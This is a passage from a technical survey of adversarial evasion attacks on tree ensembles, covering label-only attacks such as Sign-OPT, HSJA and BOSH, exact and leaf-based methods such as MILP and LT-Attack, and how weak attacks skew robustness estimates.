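The example contradicts the 2018 claim by Cheng and colleagues that g is continuous for GBDT. With only one tree and two features, g jumps from 3.35 to 2.24 at slope 1/2 and from 2.24 to 6.71 at slope 2. Their more cautious phrase, "usually continuous", is easier to defend, because g jumps only at particular directions and is continuous between them. In the Sign-OPT paper, Cheng and colleagues go further, saying that the formulation has "the advantage of smoothness". For trees this is wrong even when g has no jumps, because the slope of g changes abruptly at corners.

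Unless x₀ lies exactly on a threshold, a jump can occur only if some rays enter a wrong-label region and then leave it. In the example, the label along the 45° ray changes at 1.41, changes back at 2.83 and changes again at 4.24. Someone testing their own model could look for such regions by continuing to query along a ray after the first change.

An attack's distance measurements can easily miss these jumps. On the way down from 70°, the distance that OPT's local search returned followed the face x₁ = 3 smoothly, even through the directions where g jumps. An attacker who recorded only these distances would see a continuous curve and have no reason to suspect a closer boundary.

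Smooth boundaries can also cause jumps. If the box were a disc, a ray that touched its edge would cause the same kind of jump. In their preprint, Cheng and colleagues say their method converges "as long as the boundary is smooth", but the published version more accurately requires their objective g itself to be smooth. Neural networks can therefore have this problem too, though it is probably more common in tree ensembles because their boxes are separate.

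The example breaks the main assumptions of all the convergence results:

| Result | What it assumes | Where this fails |
|---|---|---|
| OPT's theorem | the gradient of g changes gradually | at the corner (1, 1) and at both jumps |
| OPT's weaker bound | g has a bounded slope | at both jumps |
| Sign-OPT's bound | g is smooth and its gradient has bounded length | at the corner and at both jumps |
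| HSJA's theorems | the score difference S has a gradient that changes gradually | at every face, where S jumps |

The only assumption about g that clearly survives is that it has a finite minimum.

A search can give a poor result even if the assumptions hold along its whole path. Between 20° and 0°, g equals 3 divided by the cosine of the angle, which is smooth. An attacker who stays in this range reaches a point where the gradient is zero, as OPT's theorem guarantees, but the distortion there is more than twice r*.

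### Three trees and a better point out of reach

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an ensemble of three trees, each with four leaves, over two features that range from 0 to 25. The original input is x₀ = (23, 23), where the leaf values add up to 8, so its class is +1. The sum is negative in four rectangles:

- x₁ at most 3 and x₂ at most 2
- x₁ above 3 and at most 10, x₂ above 5 and at most 10
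- x₁ above 3 and at most 5, x₂ above 10 and at most 20
- x₁ above 3 and at most 20, x₂ above 20

The attacker starts at x′ = (3, 2). Zhang and colleagues mark the points a to d on the way to the closest adversarial example and measure distance with the ℓ1 norm. The other two norms give different pictures:

| Point | Coordinates | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x′ | (3, 2) | 41 | 29.0 | 21 |
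| a | (10, 10) | 26 | 18.4 | 13 |
| corner between a and b | (5, 10) | 31 | 22.2 | 18 |
| b | (5, 20) | 21 | 18.2 | 18 |
| c | (5, 23) | 18 | 18.0 | 18 |
| d | (20, 23) | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |

An attacker at a can reach b along the boundary by lowering x₁ from 10 to 5 and then raising x₂ from 10 to 20. The ℓ1 distance first rises from 26 to 31 at the corner (5, 10), then falls to 21 at b. A search that accepts only improvements cannot take this path because the first move increases the distance. From b, raising x₂ to 23 and then x₁ to 20 steadily reduces the distance to 3.

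A search would stop at x′ and a because both are corners of wrong-label rectangles that point towards x₀. At a, raising either feature brings the attacker closer to x₀ but restores the original label, while lowering either one keeps the wrong label but increases the distance. The attacker is worse off at x′ because its rectangle doesn't touch any other wrong-label rectangle, so no path along the boundary leads to another one.

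The choice of norm also affects these traps. Under ℓ2, a and b are almost equally good. Under ℓ∞, b is worse than a, so an attacker would have no reason to move to b except as a step towards d.

Ray search gets trapped at a because of how the attacker measures distance. The ray from x₀ to a passes through (20, 20), the corner of the large rectangle that contains d. If the attacker turns the ray 1° towards the x₁ axis, the ray enters this rectangle at an ℓ2 distance of only 4.2. But Sign-OPT tests the new direction at the old distance of 18.4, at about (9.8, 10.2), and gets the original label. OPT's local search starts from the same point, moves outwards and returns 18.7. Both attacks therefore rate the new direction as slightly worse, although the boundary is more than four times closer along it.

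More information about the model does not remove the problem if the search stays local. Zhang and colleagues tested a white-box search that moves out of the current leaf box by changing one feature at a time. At x′ it stops at once, because neither raising x₁ above 3 nor raising x₂ above 2 keeps the wrong label. They compared it with a much slower search that tries moving to every other leaf of every tree, and averaged the ℓ2 distortion over 500 test examples on standard boosted models:

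| Dataset | One feature at a time | Any leaf of any tree |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.229 | 0.081 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.181 | 0.080 |
| HIGGS | 0.011 | 0.008 |

On the two image datasets, the one-feature search ended more than twice as far from the original input, even though it had full access to the model. This is good evidence that much of the difficulty comes from the geometry and that better gradient estimates alone would not solve it. The attack that Zhang and colleagues propose moves directly from a to b by changing which leaf the input reaches in one tree.

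### BOSH: sampling and discarding starting directions

An attacker stuck in a local minimum can restart from a different direction. Xiao and colleagues found that the starting direction makes a large difference on trees. When they ran Sign-OPT on a boosted model from different directions, the final distortion ranged from about 0.5 to 1.5. But if the attacker runs independent searches, most of the queries go to ones that end with high distortion. BOSH, the method Xiao and colleagues propose, reduces this waste by combining Bayesian optimisation with successive halving.

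BOSH works on top of an existing attack such as OPT or Sign-OPT:

1. Draw a pool of random starting directions and measure the boundary distance along each.
2. Run the underlying attack on every direction in the pool for a limited number of iterations.
3. Discard the searches with the largest distortions and continue with the rest.
4. Use the results so far to sample new directions in promising regions, and add them to the pool.
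5. Repeat until the pool has shrunk to the best search, and return its adversarial example.

Xiao and colleagues sample starting directions with a tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), a standard method for choosing what to try next. Despite its name, TPE has nothing to do with tree ensembles. It divides the directions tried so far into a good group and a bad group, estimates how densely each covers the space, and favours new directions where the good group is dense and the bad group is sparse. This helps if good starting directions lie near one another. In the box example, every good direction lies between 26.6° and 63.4°, so one success is strong evidence of where to look next.

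Suppose an attacker starts 32 searches that each need six rounds to finish. Running them all takes 192 rounds, while dropping the worse half after every round takes 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 63. That is about a third as many, though still over ten times as many as a single search needs. Shorter early rounds would save more but increase the risk of discarding a search that starts slowly and would have ended well. Xiao and colleagues report that BOSH needs about a tenth as many queries as running the underlying attack from many random starts.

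These are their results for ℓ2 attacks on boosted trees, where success means a final distortion below a set threshold:

| Model | OPT, average ℓ2 | OPT, success | OPT with BOSH, average ℓ2 | OPT with BOSH, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 0.169 | 52% | 0.103 | 81% |
| MNIST | 0.952 | 49% | 0.722 | 79% |

BOSH lowered the average distortion by 39% on HIGGS and by 24% on MNIST. A single OPT search therefore often ends with a much larger distortion than the same attack can find from a better start. BOSH needs more queries than one search because it keeps several going at once. The results don't show how close BOSH gets to r*, because it still relies on the same local updates and measurements and can only choose among the local minima that its searches reach.

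The MNIST baseline of 0.952 is much higher than the 0.5505 that Cheng and colleagues reported for OPT in 2018. Even with BOSH, the average is 0.722, which is 31% above the 2018 figure. Xiao and colleagues do not explain the difference.

One possible cause is that the rerun skipped OPT's selection of the best of 100 starting directions. But that should have raised the HIGGS baseline too, and the two HIGGS baselines are nearly identical, at 0.169 and 0.1704. The starting direction clearly matters on HIGGS, since BOSH brought a larger relative improvement there than on MNIST. The OPT preprint also reports the same 0.5505 without mentioning the 100 directions.

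The cause is therefore more likely to be something specific to MNIST, such as a different set of test images, a retrained model or an earlier stopping point. Comparing results within each paper is safer than comparing them between papers.

### What more starting points gain

Zhang and colleagues ran Sign-OPT, HSJA and two attacks designed for trees from 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 20 and 40 starting points, and kept the smallest distortion for each of 50 test examples. They tested standard and robust boosted models for HIGGS, Fashion-MNIST, web spam and forest cover types, under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. More starting points can lower the distortion, but the amount of computation grows in proportion to their number. Zhang and colleagues' own white-box attack found small distortions from a few starting points and was in some cases orders of magnitude faster than the others.

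The returns shrink quickly. As a rough model, suppose the final distortion of one Sign-OPT search is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range of 0.5 to 1.5 that Xiao and colleagues found, and that each search takes 14,000 queries, Sign-OPT's budget on MNIST. The expected best distortion from n independent searches is then 0.5 + 1/(n + 1):

| Starting points | Expected best distortion | Queries |
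|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 14,000 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 28,000 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 56,000 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 140,000 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 280,000 |
| 40 | 0.52 | 560,000 |

The first three extra searches lower the distortion by 0.30 and use 42,000 queries, while the last twenty lower it by 0.02 and use 280,000. An attacker who pays for queries would probably stop at about four searches, but someone testing their own model might reasonably run ten or twenty.

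In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran Sign-OPT and HSJA from one starting point each, but ran their own attack and Cube, a randomised attack for trees, from twenty each. The extra starts may therefore explain some of the gap in results between the label-only attacks and the other two.

Extra starting points help only if a reasonable share of them can reach a better region. In the example with the box, about 20% of the directions that change the label hit the box, so ten random starts find it 90% of the time if the attacker measures each one fully. If the box instead required five features, rather than two, to be above 1 and at most 2, its nearest corner would be √5 ≈ 2.24 from x₀, still closer than the face at 3. But only about one in 800 of the directions that change the label would hit it, because all five features have to increase and none can increase more than twice as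 fast as another. Forty random starts would find this box about 5% of the time, and BOSH's sampling could not favour directions towards it until one of those starts had found it.

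## Attacks that use more than the label

An attacker who can read the model's thresholds and leaf values does not have to find a closer leaf box by chance. Researchers usually measure label-only attacks on trees against MILP, which computes r* exactly, and three approximate attacks called LT-Attack, RBA-Appr and Cube. These need different kinds of access:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Result |
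|---|---|---|
| MILP | thresholds and leaf values | r*, if the solver finishes |
| LT-Attack | thresholds and leaf values | an upper bound on r* |
| RBA-Appr | thresholds, leaf values and training examples | an upper bound on r* |
| Cube | the score of any input | an adversarial example within a set budget, or none |
| Sign-OPT, HSJA | the label of any input | an upper bound on r* |

### The exact solution

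MILP minimises a linear function under linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the search for r* in this form so that a general-purpose solver can solve it. They use one variable p for each threshold test, equal to 1 if the input passes and 0 if it fails, and one variable l for each leaf, equal to 1 if the input reaches that leaf.

The toy ensemble with x₀ = (0.30, 0.40) has three tests: p₁ for x₁ ≤ 0.5, p₂ for x₁ ≤ 0.55 and p₃ for x₂ ≤ 0.6. The leaves of Tree 1 are l₁, l₂ and l₃, with values −1, −1 and +2. Those of Tree 2 are l₄ and l₅, with values −1 and +2. The constraints are:

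- p₁ ≤ p₂, because an input with x₁ ≤ 0.5 also has x₁ ≤ 0.55.
- l₁ + l₂ + l₃ = 1 and l₄ + l₅ = 1, because an input reaches one leaf in each tree.
- l₁ = p₁, l₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ 1 − l₃ and l₄ = p₂, which make each leaf agree with the tests on its path.
- −l₁ − l₂ + 2l₃ − l₄ + 2l₅ ≥ 0, which forces the sum to change sign.

The tests also determine the leaf box, and therefore its distance from x₀. For the ℓ1 norm, the solver minimises

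$$0.45 - 0.20\,p_1 - 0.05\,p_2 - 0.20\,p_3$$

The three tests have six consistent settings. Three of these change the label, at distances of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.45, so r* is 0.25. For ℓ2 the solver adds up squared gaps instead, and for ℓ∞ it minimises one extra variable that must be at least as large as every feature's gap.

The attacker can add further rules about which inputs are possible. For example, requiring exactly one of several binary columns to be 1 takes one more linear constraint. The answer is exact only up to a small margin, because an input must fall strictly beyond some thresholds. Kantchelian and colleagues use a margin of 0.0001.

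The number of variables grows linearly with model size, but the solving time can grow much faster. According to *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019), finding a single adversarial example can take up to an hour. If the solver proves that the constraints have no solution, no adversarial example exists.

If the solver is stopped before it finishes, the best solution it has found gives only an upper bound on r*. Kantchelian and colleagues trained a 1,000-tree model to resist changes to a small number of pixels, and the solver had not finished after a day on six processor cores. They then gave it a starting solution from a faster attack, which repeatedly changes whichever single feature moves the score furthest, and took the best solution it had found after an hour.

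### Why the problem is hard in general

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input, however far away, makes a tree ensemble return a positive sum. Their proof converts 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, into a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT problem has m clauses, each with three conditions on true-or-false variables, and the task is to decide whether some assignment meets at least one condition in every clause.

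Each variable in the 3-SAT problem becomes a feature, with values above 0.5 meaning true, and each of the m clauses becomes a tree with three levels of splits. The leaf where all three conditions fail returns −m, and the other leaves return +1. If an assignment satisfies every clause, the sum is m. If it fails at least one, the sum is at most −m + (m − 1) = −1. An input with a positive sum therefore exists only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

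This proof works with trees of depth three, so the general problem remains hard even when depth is limited to three. Some special cases are easy. With a single tree, the attacker can check every leaf. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) solves the ℓ∞ problem exactly for stumps, which are trees with one split. Each stump depends on one feature, and an ℓ∞ budget lets every feature change independently, so the attacker can choose the best value for each feature separately. Finding the minimal change for T stumps takes on the order of T² log T operations.

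### Changing one leaf at a time

LT-Attack, by Zhang and colleagues, moves between leaf boxes instead of nearby points. It represents an input by its leaf tuple, which is the list of the K leaves that the input reaches. Two tuples are neighbours if they differ in exactly one tree. The attack works as follows:

1. Draw random inputs until one has a wrong label, move it towards x₀ by binary search, and record its leaf tuple.
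2. Find x′, the point in the current leaf box nearest to x₀. List the trees that bound x′, meaning those whose current leaf has an edge there.
3. For each of these trees, list the other leaves that an input could reach while all the other trees keep their current leaves.
4. Compute the score and distance of each resulting tuple. Among those with a wrong label, move to the one nearest to x₀, provided that it is closer than the current one.
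5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no neighbour is closer.

In step 2, the attacker only needs to consider trees with a leaf edge that stops a feature of x′ from moving closer to its original value. Every feature that differs from its original value is blocked by such an edge, and moving it closer means crossing the edge, which changes the leaf that x′ reaches in that tree. On the HIGGS model, this leaves an average of 13.5 of the 300 trees.

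There are also few options in step 3. A tree of depth 8 has up to 255 other leaves, but only a few of them overlap the small region to which the remaining 299 trees confine the input. On HIGGS, the average is 2.1 leaves per bounding tree and 24 neighbours in total.

The attacker doesn't need to run the whole model on each neighbour. Only one leaf changes, so the new score is

$$S_{\text{new}} = S_{\text{old}} - v_{\text{old leaf}} + v_{\text{new leaf}}$$

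and the distance changes only in the features that this leaf's path tests. One iteration therefore takes about as much computation as one model query. On MNIST, a query to the 400 trees of the two classes involved takes up to 3,200 threshold tests. An iteration considers 368 neighbours on average, with up to eight features to update for each, or about 2,900 updates. Sign-OPT uses 200 queries per iteration for its sign tests alone.

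An average search on MNIST takes 159 iterations, and Zhang and colleagues run 20 searches from different starting points. If we count each iteration as one query's worth of computation, the 20 searches together take about as much computation as 3,200 queries. The attacker runs them on a copy of the model, without querying the remote service.

### Which traps LT-Attack escapes

In the earlier example with a square and a half-plane, label-only searches from x₀ = (0, 0) tended to end near (3, 0) and miss the square, whose nearest corner is (1, 1). If a single tree produces these labels, LT-Attack at (3, 0) considers every other leaf of that tree, including the square. It therefore moves to (1, 1) in one step and finds r*, even though the points in between have the original label.

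An ensemble of three trees can produce exactly the same labels:

| Tree | Returns |
|---|---|
| A | +5 if x₁ > 3, otherwise −2 |
| B | +2 if 1 < x₁ ≤ 2, otherwise −1 |
| C | +2 if 1 < x₂ ≤ 2, otherwise −1 |

To get from (3, 0) to the square, an input must change leaves in all three trees. Only Tree A has an edge at (3, 0). Changing only that tree's leaf makes the sum −4, which restores the original label, so LT-Attack stops at a distance of 3. Whether the attack escapes a trap therefore depends on how the model divides the boundary among its trees, as well as on the boundary's shape.

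Zhang and colleagues add a random step for when the search stops. The attacker changes each feature to a nearby value with a probability of 10%, tries this up to 300 times, and continues from any closer adversarial example. They also let several trees change together if they share a threshold, as trees often do on image data with only 256 pixel levels.

Choosing one leaf per step is a compromise between speed and distance. In tests without the random step, LT-Attack's final adversarial examples were 13% to 33% further from the original than those found by searching every leaf of every tree, but the attack ran 17 to 102 times faster.

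### What the local-optimality theorem guarantees

When LT-Attack stops, no neighbour of its final tuple is a closer adversarial example. Zhang and colleagues prove a stronger result about the leaves contained in all neighbouring tuples that are closer to x₀, whatever their label. No valid combination of these leaves gives a closer adversarial example, even if it changes many trees at once.

The proof relies on the score being a sum. Suppose a better combination did exist. Of the trees it changes, pick the one whose change helps the attacker most, or hurts least, and make only that change. If it helps, the label stays wrong. If it hurts, then every other change in the combination hurts at least as much, and since the label is still wrong after all of them, it must also be wrong after just one. Either way, the attack would have had a closer neighbour to move to and would not have stopped. (The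 printed proof picks from all K trees, which could select one that doesn't change. Restricting the choice to changed trees fixes this.)

The theorem does not cover leaves that no closer neighbour contains. In the ensemble with trees A, B and C, the square requires a leaf of Tree B and a leaf of Tree C that appear in none of the closer neighbours of (3, 0), so the guarantee holds even though the distance is more than twice r*. The choice of norm also matters. In their own three-tree example, Zhang and colleagues show the attack moving from the point a = (10, 10) to the nearest adversarial example under ℓ1, but they use a as an example of a stopping point under ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ distance at a is 13, and r* is 3.

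They also compared the final tuples with the exact solutions, again without the random step. On the diabetes model, the tuples and solutions were identical for at least half of the test examples. On HIGGS, the tuples differed from the solutions in a median of 23 of the 300 trees. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an attack able to change eight trees at once could probably reach the exact solution for half of the HIGGS examples. Considering all such changes would take far more computation per step.

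### Cube's random search with scores

Cube needs the model's score but no knowledge of the trees. Andriushchenko and Hein designed it to find adversarial examples within a fixed ℓ∞ budget ε. The attacker tries to lower the margin yF(x), where F(x) is the sum of all the trees' outputs and y is the true label, +1 or −1. The model misclassifies the input once the margin is negative.

In each iteration, the attacker picks a random set of features, moves each one up or down by 2ε, and clips the result to within ε of the original value. Every feature that has moved is therefore at one end of its permitted range. The attacker keeps the new point only if the margin falls. By default, each feature has a 50% chance of being picked, although Zhang and colleagues describe the step as changing "a few coordinates".

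Cube's steps span the whole permitted range, so they are much more likely to cross a tree's threshold than ZOO's small steps. This is why Cube can work on trees when ZOO does not.

The scores are also essential. Suppose an adversarial example requires ten particular features to be at particular ends of their ranges. One random proposal from the original input has a 1 in 4¹⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of getting all ten right. With scores, the attacker can often find the right changes a few at a time by keeping each batch that lowers the margin. An attacker who sees only labels can't tell one proposal from another until one changes the label.

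Zhang and colleagues list Cube as a black-box attack in their comparison, alongside Sign-OPT and HSJA. Andriushchenko and Hein also call it black-box, which is correct in that the attacker never sees the trees. But Cube gets a number from each query, while the label-only attacks get at most one bit, so the attacks being compared don't have equal access to the model.

Cube can miss adversarial examples in the interior of the permitted range. In the example with the square, a budget of 1.5 lets the attacker try (1.5, 1.5), which is inside the square. With a budget of 2.9, each feature can only be at 0, 2.9 or −2.9, and the model labels all of these points correctly. A larger budget can therefore make the attack fail, which is a problem when using binary search over ε to find the smallest distortion. Andriushchenko and Hein consider such cases unlikely for small budgets, and for many of their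 models the errors Cube finds exactly match a provable limit.

Cube's ℓ2 results need particularly careful interpretation because the attack does not try to minimise ℓ2 distance. Changing each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image by ε gives an ℓ2 distortion of 28ε.

### Starting from training examples

RBA-Appr uses the training data to decide which leaf boxes to check. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) first describes an exact version that finds the nearest point in every box with a different label and returns the closest one. This is practical for a single tree but not for a large ensemble. The approximate version checks only the boxes that contain the nearest training examples of another class. The experiments on random forests used 100 such boxes.

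In the toy ensemble, suppose a training example of the other class lies at (0.70, 0.50), in the box where x₁ is above 0.55 and x₂ is at most 0.6. The nearest point of that box to x₀ is 0.25 away, so this one example is enough to find r* under ℓ2. A binary search along the straight line from x₀ to the example would end at a distance of 0.258, because it also changes x₂ unnecessarily.

However, most boxes contain no training example. The HIGGS training set has 10.5 million examples, so at most 10.5 million boxes contain one, while the thresholds allow up to about 10⁹⁶ boxes. The method also assumes that the model classifies the chosen training examples correctly. If the model misclassifies one, its box may have the same label as x₀, in which case the point the method returns is not adversarial. An implementation should check this, especially for datasets like HIGGS, where the random forest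 of Zhang and colleagues classifies only 70% of test examples correctly.

Yang and colleagues compared their attacks with OPT under ℓ∞. On random forests, RBA-Appr found smaller changes on five of nine datasets and OPT on three, with one tie. An attack with access to the trees and the data can therefore still do poorly if it searches too few boxes. On single decision trees, where they could compute the smallest possible change, OPT's average change was 1.3 to 2.0 times as large, so label-only search can be far from optimal even on one tree.

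### Verification and repeated attacks

Exact solvers are too slow for many uses, so researchers have also looked for faster ways to prove that a model is robust. Andriushchenko and Hein use a test for a given radius. For each tree, they find the leaf value reachable within that radius that is least favorable to the original prediction, then add up these values. If the sum has the same sign as the model's original output, no adversarial example exists within that radius.

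The test can be too cautious because it treats the trees separately. In the ensemble with trees A, B and C, a perturbation within an ℓ2 radius of 1.2 can reach the +2 leaf of Tree B or that of Tree C, but not both at once. The test still adds both leaf values, so it fails to prove robustness at this radius, although r* is 1.41.

Veritas, a method from 2021, treats each leaf as a node in a graph and links leaves from different trees if one input can reach both. Chen, Zhang and colleagues had already used this representation for verification. A heuristic search then picks leaves that are all linked to one another until it has one from each tree. Veritas searches within a fixed ℓ∞ distance of the original input for the input that changes the score the most, so its adversarial examples tend to be misclassified with high confidence but not to be the closest ones to the original.

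Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) speed up both Veritas and MILP for repeated attacks on the same model in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*. They found that adversarial examples for different inputs tend to change the same features. In each of two sets of 10,000 adversarial examples, one for an MNIST model and one for a web spam model, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples.

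The method first attacks up to 500 inputs and counts how often each feature changes. It keeps the 5% of features that change most often, and enlarges this set in stages to at most 40% if too many attacks fail. For each later input, it fixes all features outside the set at their original values. A split on a fixed feature has only one possible outcome, so the attacker can delete the other branch and search smaller trees. Any adversarial example for the smaller trees also works on the full model.

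A failure on the smaller trees doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, since one might require changing a fixed feature. On average, this happened for 6.4% of inputs, with sets that contained 19.1% of the features. A second version of the method therefore runs the full search whenever the quick one fails. On boosted trees, the quick search alone made MILP 2.4 to 6.6 times faster, and the second version made it 1.6 to 5.5 times faster.

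The fallback version finds an adversarial example whenever the full search can, but not necessarily the closest one. If the quick search succeeds, MILP has minimised the distance over the selected features only, so the result is an upper bound on r*. The fallback version therefore works for measuring how often attacks succeed within a budget, but not for computing exact distances.

In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Cascioli and colleagues call Veritas the fastest approximate attack on tree ensembles they know of.

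A label-only attacker might use the same regularity. After attacking some inputs, the attacker could rank the features by how much the attacks changed them and restrict later searches to the top of the list. If a fifth of MNIST's pixels were enough, the direction HSJA estimates from 200 probes on a flat boundary would have a cosine of about 0.67 with the best direction in the smaller space, compared with 0.37 in the full one. Cascioli and colleagues tested only attacks that can read the trees, so it is unclear how well this would work with labels alone.

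## Distortion and running time on the same boosted trees

Seeing only labels hurts an attacker much more on some models than on others. The main evidence is a 2020 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, who ran Sign-OPT, HSJA, Cube, RBA-Appr, LT-Attack and MILP on the same boosted trees. Sign-OPT's average ℓ∞ distortion was 16% above r*, the minimum possible, on a small breast-cancer model and 14 times r* on MNIST.

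### The 2020 setup

Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained the standard models with XGBoost on nine public datasets for their work on verification. The models vary a lot in size. The breast-cancer model has 10 features and 4 trees, while the MNIST model has 784 features and 200 trees for each of its ten classes. Every feature runs from 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ distortion of 0.1 means no feature moves by more than a tenth of its range.

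Each dataset also has a robust model, trained to keep its predictions when the features shift by up to a set amount (0.3 for MNIST). A tenth dataset, of measurements from a Bosch production line, has only a robust model.

Zhang and colleagues used 500 test examples for each standard model and 5,000 for each robust one, or the whole test set if it was smaller. The exact solver was too slow for that many examples. On the standard HIGGS model under ℓ∞, it took 52 minutes per example, or about 43 hours for the 50 examples they gave it. All tasks had 20 threads. Sign-OPT and HSJA each started from one adversarial example, while Cube and LT-Attack each started from 20.

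### Results on standard models

These are the averages under ℓ∞, with the ratio to r* in brackets and the running time per example:

| Method | Breast cancer | HIGGS | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.258 (1.2×), 0.31 s | 0.009 (2.3×), 0.47 s | 0.195 (13.9×), 3.7 s |
| HSJA | 0.256 (1.2×), 0.07 s | 0.012 (3.0×), 0.16 s | 0.117 (8.4×), 28.7 s |
| RBA-Appr | 0.247 (1.1×), 0.0008 s | 0.099 (25×), 55 s | 0.983 (70×), 4.1 s |
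| Cube | 0.530 (2.4×), 0.23 s | 0.005 (1.3×), 0.86 s | 0.056 (4.0×), 4.4 s |
| LT-Attack | 0.235 (1.1×), 0.001 s | 0.004 (1.0×), 0.04 s | 0.029 (2.1×), 0.24 s |
| MILP (exact) | 0.222, 0.013 s | 0.004, 52 min | 0.014, 375 s |

And under ℓ2 (which Cube does not minimise):

| Method | Breast cancer | HIGGS | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.310 (1.1×), 0.81 s | 0.015 (2.1×), 1.0 s | 1.20 (28×), 8.7 s |
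| HSJA | 0.370 (1.3×), 0.07 s | 0.015 (2.1×), 0.15 s | 1.45 (34×), 23.7 s |
| RBA-Appr | 0.352 (1.3×), 0.0008 s | 0.196 (28×), 56 s | 5.38 (125×), 4.1 s |
| Cube | 0.678 (2.4×), 0.25 s | 0.013 (1.9×), 0.91 s | 0.310 (7.2×), 6.7 s |
| LT-Attack | 0.283 (1.0×), 0.001 s | 0.008 (1.1×), 0.04 s | 0.072 (1.7×), 0.24 s |
| MILP (exact) | 0.280, 0.011 s | 0.007, 13 min | 0.043, 32.5 s |

The HIGGS ratios are rough because the distances have only one or two significant digits. Sign-OPT's 2.3 under ℓ∞, for example, could be anything from 1.9 to 2.7.

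On MNIST, Sign-OPT's average ℓ∞ distortion is about 50 of the 255 grey levels, although a change of fewer than 4 levels would have been enough to cause a misclassification.

The number of features seems to matter most. On the five datasets with 8 to 54 features, both label-only attacks ended with distortions of 1.1 to 3.0 times r* in every norm Zhang and colleagues used. On the four with 254 or 784 features, the distortions were 4.3 to 56 times r*. The number of trees explains much less, since the HIGGS model has 300 trees and ratios of at most 3.0, while the web-spam model has 100 trees and ratios of 11 to 56. The effect of the number of features fits the earlier estimate that 200 probes give a nearly correct direction with 28 features and a mostly random one with 784.

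The gap is even wider under ℓ1. In a smaller test on 50 MNIST images, Zhang and colleagues report an average distortion of 22.8 for Sign-OPT, 110 times the exact r* of 0.207. Random noise with Sign-OPT's ℓ2 length of 1.20, spread over all 784 pixels, would have an ℓ1 norm of about 27. Sign-OPT therefore probably changes most of the image a little, although small changes to far fewer pixels would be enough to change the prediction.

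Attacks with more access to the model can do worse than label-only attacks. RBA-Appr uses the trees and the training data, but on HIGGS its ℓ∞ distortion was 11 times Sign-OPT's and it took over 100 times as long. Cube uses the model's scores, but its distortion on the breast-cancer model was about twice that of either label-only attack.

Someone who owns a small model has little reason to run a label-only attack. MILP solved the breast-cancer model exactly in 0.013 seconds, faster than either label-only attack. Under ℓ2, Sign-OPT was slower than MILP on four of the nine standard models, including the 1,000-tree model that separates 2s from 6s, where Sign-OPT took 7.3 seconds and MILP took 2.5.

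### Sign-OPT or HSJA?

Which label-only attack got closer depended mainly on the norm. Counting datasets:

| Models and norm | Sign-OPT closer | HSJA closer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞ | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Robust, ℓ∞ | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Standard, ℓ2 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Robust, ℓ2 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

On the standard models under ℓ∞, Sign-OPT found closer adversarial examples than HSJA for web spam (0.013 against 0.023), forest cover types (0.047 against 0.074) and HIGGS (0.009 against 0.012). HSJA's were much closer on the three image models (0.065 against 0.155 on Fashion-MNIST, for example) and slightly closer on the two medical datasets. HSJA has a version built for ℓ∞, which probably helps.

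Some of the differences are too small to matter, but others are not. On web spam under ℓ2, HSJA's average distortion was 0.112 and Sign-OPT's was 0.023, so an attacker who chose HSJA for its speed would have ended up, on average, almost five times as far from the original input. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why HSJA did so badly there.

HSJA was faster than Sign-OPT on every model except standard MNIST, taking between a half and a fifth as long under ℓ∞ and between a quarter and an eleventh as long under ℓ2. HSJA's running time hardly depended on the norm, but Sign-OPT's was 1.6 to 3.2 times as long under ℓ2 as under ℓ∞. Some of Sign-OPT's advantage under ℓ2 may therefore come from a longer search. An attacker with a time limit could run HSJA from at least four starting points in the time Sign-OPT takes for one ℓ2 search, and this might change which attack does better.

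The exception, standard MNIST, is almost certainly an anomaly. The results table gives HSJA 28.7 seconds under ℓ∞, with a footnote saying that its running time fluctuates, while the introduction to the same paper gives 1.8 seconds for the same test. The shorter time is much more plausible, because HSJA took 1.8 seconds on Fashion-MNIST, which has the same number of features and trees, and 1.7 seconds on the robust MNIST model. Zhang and colleagues also say that LT-Attack is 3 to 72 times faster than the other approximate attacks. This range fits their HSJA times except on standard MNIST, where the longer time would make LT-Attack 121 times faster. The anomaly affects only the running time, not the distortion of 0.117.

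### How a weak attack distorts a robustness estimate

Developers often use an attack to check whether robust training has worked. They attack the model before and after and compare the average distortions. On MNIST, the answer depends mostly on which attack they use:

| Method | Standard, ℓ∞ | Robust, ℓ∞ | Change, ℓ∞ | Change, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILP (exact) | 0.014 | 0.270 | 19× | 16× |
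| LT-Attack | 0.029 | 0.290 | 10× | 13× |
| Cube | 0.056 | 0.296 | 5.3× | 4.3× |
| HSJA | 0.117 | 0.389 | 3.3× | 2.1× |
| Sign-OPT | 0.195 | 0.513 | 2.6× | 2.6× |
| RBA-Appr | 0.983 | 0.690 | 0.7× | 0.8× |

Measured with the exact solver, robust training increased the ℓ∞ distance about 19-fold, and both models classify 98.0% of test images correctly. Measured with Sign-OPT, the increase is 2.6-fold, which makes a very successful defence look modest. Measured with RBA-Appr, robust training appears to have made the model less robust.

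The weak attacks overestimate r* mainly on the standard model. Sign-OPT's overestimate is a factor of 14 there, but only 1.9 on the robust model. Robust training probably removes many of the small wrong-label boxes close to the input. Sign-OPT rarely found these boxes, so removing them changes its result much less than it changes r*.

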